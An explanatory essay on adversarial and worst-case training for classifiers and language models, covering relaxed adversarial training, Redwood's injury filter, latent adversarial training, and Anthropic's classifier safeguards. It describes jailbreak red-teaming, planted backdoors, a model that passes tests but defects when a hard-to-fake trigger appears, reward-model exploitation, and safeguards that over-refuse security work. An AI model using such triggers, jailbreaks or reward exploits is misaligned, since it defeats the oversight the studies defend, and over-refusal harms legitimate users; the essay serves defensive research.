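An average over perturbations and a search for the worst one are more closely related than they look. In *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2021), the starting point is that the inner maximum is the smallest number t that satisfies L(θ, x + δ, y) ≤ t for every δ in S. This turns one difficult search into infinitely many simple constraints, which is where the word "semi-infinite" comes from. Duality, the tool that robust optimisation uses for linear programmes, then assigns a weight to each constraint. The weights add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution λ over perturbations, and adversarial training becomes

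min over θ of max over λ of E[ L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with δ drawn from λ.

The adversary may choose a different distribution λ over perturbations for each example. Training with random noise fixes λ in advance, whereas adversarial training uses the λ with the highest expected loss. Under some mathematical conditions, the weight of a perturbation is proportional to the amount by which its loss exceeds a cut-off, and is zero below the cut-off. For four perturbations with losses of 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 2 and a cut-off of 0.5, the weights are 0, 0, 0.25 and 0.75, and the expected loss is 1.75. As the cut-off rises towards 2, all the weight moves to the worst perturbation. The expected loss under a distribution spread over many perturbations can generally only approach the maximum loss, but training can get close without finding the single worst perturbation.

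In practice, the trainer samples harmful perturbations by following the gradient and adding random noise at each step. Without the noise, this is ordinary PGD.

Robey and colleagues also use duality to control the drop in clean accuracy, by minimising the robust loss subject to a limit on the average loss on unaltered pictures. The developer sets this limit directly, whereas with TRADES they have to guess a weight between the two losses and see what accuracy results. In the 2022 experiments on CIFAR-10, the method reached 84.8% clean accuracy and 50.0% under a PGD attack, compared with 84.4% and 47.1% for ordinary PGD training. This is a useful gain, but it does not remove the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

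### A rule for choosing

The choice of objective depends first on how the conditions the system faces arise. If an opponent can search for failures and repeat any that work, the frequency of those failures in past data is a poor guide, and the designer should use the worst case over a set of changes the opponent could really make. CVaR and probabilistic robustness are suitable when nobody is looking for the system's weak points and the conditions come from weather, worn sensors or ordinary users.

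If no adversary is searching for failures, the choice of objective depends on how much harm one failure does. When each error does little harm and the harms add up, as in sorting holiday photographs, the average is the right objective. When a bad enough error can't be offset by many good results, CVaR is better, with a smaller α for more serious harm. If even one failure in a million is unacceptable, the designer needs worst-case analysis and proofs, because random samples will rarely contain the cases that matter.

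The less is known about the frequencies, the larger the family of distributions should be. A call centre with millions of similar calls on record can use a single distribution. A carmaker that knows snow makes up 5% to 10% of driving conditions can use that range. A hospital that knows its groups of patients but not their future proportions can use worst-group training, though it should first try sampling the groups equally, which is simpler and often works as well.

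## Worst-case training of language models

An engineer can write an image classifier's worst case as a formula. For example, the adversary may change each pixel by at most 8 levels, and the classifier fails if it returns the wrong label. But a language model accepts any text, and its worst failures, such as helping someone make a weapon, have no exact definition. People can usually recognise such a failure, but they can't read every answer, and no computer can test every text a user might type.

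Developers therefore follow the min-max objective only loosely. People or other models act as the adversary by looking for texts that make the model behave badly, and the developers train the model on whatever texts this search finds.

### Why a good average is not enough

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that a powerful system could quickly do irreversible damage if it failed catastrophically. Good average performance on the training distribution would therefore not be enough, because the system must never fail too badly, even on unfamiliar inputs or with a tiny probability. He thought the difficulty of ensuring this was one of the most likely reasons researchers might never align AI built with existing methods.

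Even a long record of clean tests can leave plenty of room for failure, as a calculation in Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* shows. Suppose a model passes n tests and then runs m times in deployment, and every run has the same unknown chance of failure. If every value of that chance seemed equally likely at the start, the probability of at least one failure in deployment is

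m / (n + m + 1).

After 100,000 clean tests, the chance of at least one failure is 1% over the next 1,000 runs, 50% over the next 100,000 and 99.9% over the next 100 million. Hubinger calls the starting assumption conservative, since failures may well be rarer than it implies. But the calculation also makes the optimistic assumption that deployment is exactly like testing.

Christiano wanted to rule out only failures in which a model applies its intelligence to a harmful end. Honest mistakes and inaction would not count. He hoped this narrower requirement would make training a useful model only slightly harder, and he saw three ways to meet it: adversarial training, verification and transparency.

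In adversarial training, an adversary searches for inputs that cause a catastrophe, and the developer trains the model to handle them. But some failures will always be too hard for the search to find. Christiano imagined that finding the Nth failure takes 2<sup>N</sup> seconds. A year of searching would then find the first 23 failures, and users who ran the model for a combined thousand years would encounter ten more.

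Verification would prove that no input causes a catastrophe. Even small image classifiers are hard to verify with existing methods, and verifying a language model also requires a precise definition of what counts as catastrophic. Christiano suggested using a slow, trusted model as that definition. The model could be useful even if it were too slow for everyday use, because the developer would need it only to prove that a faster model always behaves acceptably. Somebody would still have to make the slow model trustworthy.

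Transparency means examining a model's internal computations. Christiano argued that training makes a part of a model intelligent only if that part is active during training. A failure that requires intelligence must therefore use some of the same parts under different conditions, so researchers might find it by studying how the model processes its training data. But developers who repeatedly discard models with visible problems may end up with one whose problems they can't see. He advised developers who find a potential catastrophe this way and have doubts about their methods to treat it as a near miss and rethink the project.

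Critics replied that the adversary has to find every way the model could fail, because a single missed failure could cause a catastrophe. Even if the search did find them all, the developer would have no strong reason to believe it had. Attacks again give only a lower bound on worst-case error, and here there is no perturbation set small enough to allow a proof of robustness.

### Searching over descriptions

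Some inputs are impossible to produce during training. In an example that Hubinger takes from Christiano, a model behaves well unless its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that mathematicians published as a challenge. Nobody has published the factors, so no adversary can write the input that triggers the bad behaviour. If someone publishes them one day, the model could check them with a single multiplication. A model could pass its tests and misbehave later by using any condition that is easy to check but hard to fake.

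Christiano's remedy, which Hubinger develops, is relaxed adversarial training. The adversary only has to describe a situation in which the model would behave unacceptably, for example "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048". Christiano called such a description a pseudo-input. He required that the adversary can easily find a pseudo-input on which the model would behave unacceptably, if one exists, and that a good model can still fairly easily behave acceptably on every pseudo-input.

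These conditions pull against each other. If the adversary may offer "a situation that would make this model want to kill everyone", it can condemn any model, including a perfectly safe one. Hubinger deals with this by weighting each description α by how likely it is to come true:

penalty = max over α of Pr[ α occurs in deployment ] × Pr[ unacceptable behaviour, given α ].

If there is a 10% chance that someone publishes the factors while the model is in use, and the model would certainly misbehave if they did, the penalty is at least 0.1. For a safe model, the description about killing everyone adds almost nothing to the penalty, because its first probability is close to zero even though its second is 1.

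The adversary no longer has to factor the number, but someone has to estimate how the model would behave in a situation that nobody can create. Hubinger proposes that an enhanced version of the model, perhaps a person working with copies of it, should make the estimate. That version could be untrustworthy for the same reasons as the original. It also needs a way to see inside the model, and Hubinger concludes that the approach has little chance of working without much better transparency tools. Setting the weights also requires forecasting again, because each situation needs a probability.

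### A filter for injuries in stories

The first detailed trial of Christiano's idea used ordinary adversarial training with inputs that people could write. Daniel Ziegler led the trial at the nonprofit Redwood Research. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), he explains that Christiano divides alignment into two problems: people may be unable to tell whether an output is good, and a system may cause a rare catastrophe even if people could have recognised it. The trial isolated the second problem by using a task that anyone can judge.

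In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), a language model takes three sentences of fan fiction and generates the next one. A "catastrophe" is any sentence that describes a new injury to a character. A second model, the classifier, estimates the probability that a sentence is a catastrophe. If the estimate is above a threshold, the system discards the sentence and the language model generates another.

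The researchers set the threshold at about 0.18%, so a sentence fails if the classifier assigns it at least a 1 in 550 chance of injury. The filter rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences and more than half of everything the language model proposed. Story quality barely suffered. Raters who compared filtered with unfiltered sentences preferred the filtered ones 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss.

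Hired contractors then played the adversary. They wrote stories with injuries that the classifier missed, first unaided and later with software that suggested edits. Another language model paraphrased some of their examples to make more. Ziegler and colleagues retrained the classifier after each round and measured how long the contractors needed to find another failure:

| | Before adversarial training | After |
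|---|---|---|
| Time per failure, unaided | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Time per failure, with software | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in random test | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless sentences rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |

Adversarial training made failures about twice as hard to find without reducing ordinary performance. Later classifiers caught most of the examples that had fooled earlier ones. Most of the examples that fooled the final classifier also fooled its predecessors, which suggests that the training removed weaknesses without creating many new ones.

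The last two rows reflect the threshold more than the training. The random test contained 100,033 sentences, 2.4% of which described injuries, and the classifier missed two before it had seen any adversarial examples. With so few misses, the test could not have detected an improvement. Ziegler and colleagues point out that their best and worst classifiers differed by a single sentence.

The team had hoped for a system that, as far as they could tell, never let an injury through. They later wrote that they had fallen well short and that their first announcement had been too positive. One of them had used the software to write a blatantly gory passage in about 40 minutes, and the final classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, below the 0.18% threshold for rejection. When they raised the threshold to 50%, the classifier passed more than 99% of the software-assisted examples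 held back from training. It had learned to give such examples a slightly higher probability of containing an injury, but not to recognise the injuries in them.

The team suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier recognising telltale signs in the contractors' writing. If so, the result resembles catastrophic overfitting, in which image classifiers learn to recognise the training attack. The contractors had found simple tricks and repeated them, and the team updated the classifier only once during the final round. More frequent updates might have forced the contractors to find new tricks. The injuries they described were also mostly borderline, because the team rewarded low classifier scores rather than severity.

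The researchers did not regard the trial as proof that the approach fails. Their classifier had only 304 million parameters and often failed because it did not understand the story. They proposed that later trials use failures that only a competent model can produce, such as a vivid description of a wound. A model that can write one should also be able to learn not to.

### Training against changes to a model's internal states

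Latent adversarial training implements part of the relaxed approach. The adversary changes the network's activations, the numbers its layers pass to one another, instead of the text. This makes the search much easier because the adversary can adjust activations by any amount and follow the gradient, as it does with pixels. Text consists of separate words, so it can't be changed in such small steps.

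Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, split the model into two parts. The first part, f, turns a prompt x into activations, and the second, g, turns activations into an answer. For each harmful prompt they have a refusal y and a harmful answer ỹ. The adversary and the trainer solve different problems:

- **Adversary:** min over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ), with the length of δ at most ε
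- **Trainer:** min over θ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y)

The adversary looks for the small change δ that makes the harmful answer most likely, and the trainer teaches the model to refuse anyway. In older versions, the adversary only made the refusal less likely. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the older approach did about as well against some attacks and much worse against others. In practice, the adversary changes four layers at once, each with its own limit.

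A changed activation is a kind of pseudo-input, because it may not correspond to any text that a person could write. The method can therefore prepare a model for undiscovered attacks. It can also waste training on activations that never occur, or teach the model to refuse when its activations look like those for a harmless prompt. To limit the damage, Sheshadri and colleagues also trained on ordinary conversations.

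The tests used direct harmful requests and five kinds of jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give answers its developers trained it to refuse. The table shows the results for Llama3-8B-instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters. The last method combines refusal training with adversarial changes to the model's numerical representation of the input and to its later activations.

| Training | Mean success of five attacks | Most successful attack | Harmless requests answered | Score on MMLU, a knowledge test |
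|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.8% | 48.8% | 100% | 63.8% |
| Refusal training | 7.2% | 14.3% | 100% | 63.9% |
| Refusal and latent adversarial training | 2.2% | 6.8% | 99.8% | 61.3% |

The added training cut the attacks' mean success rate to less than a third of the rate under refusal training alone. It took nine times as much computation, which is low by the standards of the field. On an older model, Llama2-7B-chat, the latent method matched or beat a rival method that searched for adversarial texts on all but one measure. The rival method took 6,558 times as much computation as refusal training.

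The attack figures may be too high or too low. An automated grader scored the attacks, and for some of them, most of the successes it recorded may have been false alarms. But the researchers still jailbroke the Llama 3 model by hand.

The method can also help fix models that misbehave only when a hidden trigger is present. Sheshadri and colleagues planted such backdoors in models and then tried to remove them without knowing the triggers. Adding latent adversarial training to a standard fine-tuning method made the removal much more effective, whereas an earlier study had found that training on adversarial texts could strengthen a backdoor. The trainer still needed a rough idea of the bad behaviour, because without one a developer has no harmful answer ỹ to give the adversary.

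### Trained safeguards around a model

A developer can also leave the language model as it is and train a separate classifier to guard it, as Redwood did. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes such a system for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developers write a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not discuss. For example, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model uses the list to generate many artificial conversations, including translations and imitations of known attacks, and the developers train the classifiers on them.

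The constitution takes the place of the perturbation set. It covers far more than a pixel limit does, but nobody can search it completely or prove anything about it. The training also averages over sampled attacks instead of finding the worst one.

Anthropic first tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning here a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. In more than 3,000 hours, 183 people failed to find one. However, the prototype refused too many harmless questions and used too much computation to be practical. For a revised version, Anthropic generated 10,000 attacks and reported three figures:

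- The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%.
- Refusals of ordinary users' harmless questions rose by 0.38 percentage points.
- The computation needed to run the model rose by 23.7%.

A fixed collection of attacks is a weak test, because adaptive attackers, who study a defence before trying to break it, have defeated many defences. In February 2025 Anthropic put the system online and invited the public to attack it. It held for five days, but by the end of the week four of the 339 participants had got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Attacks were easier than in reality in one respect, because an automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to try out the instructions to learn that.

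Anthropic's next version is more robust and uses much less compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four designs. The older design used one classifier for questions and another for answers. The "exchange" classifier reads each answer together with the question, since an answer can look harmless on its own. The two-stage design sends every conversation to a small classifier, which passes suspicious conversations to a larger classifier. The production design replaces the small classifier with a probe.

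Testers tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a serious failure if it worked on more than five of them, with answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| Design | Serious failures | Attempts | Failures per million attempts | Added computation, relative to older design | Ordinary queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
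| Exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Production | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The savings in computation are clear. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the production system would add only about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4. The evidence on robustness is weaker because serious failures are so rare. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 failures on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The data don't show whether the production design is more or less robust than the two-stage design. The testers also faced different questions and rewards for some designs.

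The time testers need to find an attack is another measure of robustness, as it was in the injury trial. Testers took 30 hours to find the production system's one serious failure, and in about 1,700 hours none found a universal jailbreak, an attack that worked on all eight questions. They had found four such attacks on the older design, after 27 hours each on average. The two-stage design also seemed to have none, until experts outside the reward programme found some with substantial effort and automated tools. A report of no universal jailbreak therefore shows only that a particular group of testers found none in the hours they spent.

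Attacks can also make a model's answers less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks on the older design to a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The difference worried them because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

### How the probe works

A probe multiplies the guarded model's activations by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score for harmfulness. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. For a typical open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word), against 8 billion for even a small separate classifier. In production, the probe passes about 5.5% of conversations to the larger classifier,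 and the system then uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide.

Training the probe raises a problem that falls between the average and the worst case. Each training conversation has a single label, harmful or harmless, but the probe has to give a score after every token so that it can stop an answer midway. A harmful conversation may begin innocently, and training the probe to flag its opening would cause false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over 16 neighbouring tokens and weight the loss at each position t by

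w<sub>t</sub> = e<sup>z<sub>t</sub>/τ</sup> / Σ e<sup>z<sub>s</sub>/τ</sup>,

where z<sub>t</sub> is the averaged score, the sum runs over all positions s, and τ is a constant. If three positions have scores of −2, 0 and 3 and τ is 1, their weights are 0.6%, 4.7% and 94.7%. A very large τ gives the ordinary average over positions, and a τ close to zero leaves only the position with the highest score. In a harmless conversation, that position is the worst false alarm, so training concentrates on removing it. In a harmful one, the probe can score the innocent opening as harmless with almost no penalty.

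### Over-refusal

Making image classifiers robust lowers their accuracy on unaltered pictures. In language models, much of the loss in performance is over-refusal, in which the model or its safeguard refuses a harmless request. Sheshadri and colleagues measured this on Llama2-7B-chat with harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones. The original model answered 97.6% of them, but only 93.6% after refusal training and 93.8% after the compute-intensive training on adversarial texts. With latent adversarial training added, it answered 96.2%. Llama 3 answered almost as many of these requests as before, but its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 2.5 points.

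The injury filter avoided this problem because of its task. When it rejected a harmless sentence, the language model wrote another without the reader noticing, though this took two or more attempts per sentence. An assistant asked a chemistry question has to answer that particular question. If a filter wrongly rejects the answer, the user gets a refusal, and a second attempt on the same subject may well be rejected too. A threshold as strict as Redwood's, which rejects a quarter of harmless text, would make an assistant refuse too often to be useful.

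Anthropic's production system refused 0.05% of queries in a month of real traffic. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. That figure overstates the improvement, because Cunningham and colleagues measured 0.073% for their own version of the original system, which makes the drop about a third. The production system also refused a slightly higher share of queries than the exchange and two-stage designs.

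An average refusal rate can also hide a badly served group, just as average accuracy can. If 1% of queries concern biology or chemistry and all the wrongful refusals fall on them, an overall rate of 0.05% means that one in twenty of those queries is wrongly refused. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe on its own flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their other classifiers did.

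Security researchers complained of something similar when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. InternetUA's *Блокує безпечні промпти* (2026) ("Blocks safe prompts"), citing a TechCrunch story, reported that within a day Valentina Palmiotti of IBM said the model rejected anything even loosely related to security, including a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche of the startup Tolmo said that it treated a request for secure code as security work and switched him to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. These are individual complaints, so they don't establish how often the problem occurs. They do show that a cautious threshold can block people who defend computer systems, because they ask many of the same questions as attackers.

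Suiche nevertheless thought the strictness was justified as a starting point, because he would rather see a company start with tight limits and relax them than accidentally let dangerous requests through. That is reasonable if one missed request could do far more harm than many refusals. Passing the request to an older model also makes a false alarm less harmful, because the user still gets an answer.

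### Whether robustness will keep lagging behind ability

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that worst-case robustness may continue to lag behind average performance even in very advanced systems, so greater capability alone may not make models better at resisting attacks.

Worst-case training also addresses problems that arise without malicious users. When developers train a language model to score well with a second model that predicts human preferences, training pushes the language model towards answers that the second model overrates, even if they are bad. The language model becomes an adversary without anybody intending it, and the better it gets at its task, the more of the second model's errors it can exploit. Methods that only imitate human examples are less vulnerable because they don't reward the language model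 for finding such errors.

FAR.AI's strongest evidence comes from the board game Go. Its researchers trained an opponent against KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. The opponent won 97% of its games, though its training took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Go should have been a hard case for the attackers, because learning by playing against opponents should make a program robust to them. KataGo also searches ahead before it moves, and the attack still worked when KataGo searched far more deeply than superhuman play requires.

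In 2022, the leading method for certified robustness on ImageNet was 84% accurate on unaltered images, four years behind ordinary networks. For language models, FAR.AI cites the injury trial, where failures remained after a lot of adversarial training.

FAR.AI gives some evidence that more capable systems could be more robust. Pretraining on large, general datasets improves the robustness of image classifiers. Many failures also seem to come from a lack of ability. KataGo is known to misjudge positions that require careful counting, and a more capable Go program might not. Systems with general, human-level ability could be robust, even though neither generality nor superhuman skill in one game has been enough so far.

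FAR.AI counts the problem as solved once nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if many smaller failures remain. It estimated a 20% chance of a solution before AI transforms society, a 45% chance of a later solution, and a 35% chance that the problem is never solved. These figures are the researchers' own judgements.

Constitutional Classifiers are partial evidence against the pessimistic view. By FAR.AI's standard, a safeguard that adds 1% to computation and takes skilled people many hours to get past is real progress, at least for questions about a few kinds of weapon. But the improvement came from training classifiers for one narrow purpose, so it is little evidence of whether models become more robust as they become more capable. Models became far more capable between 2023 and 2026, and Anthropic still writes that no AI system on the market has perfectly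 robust defences.
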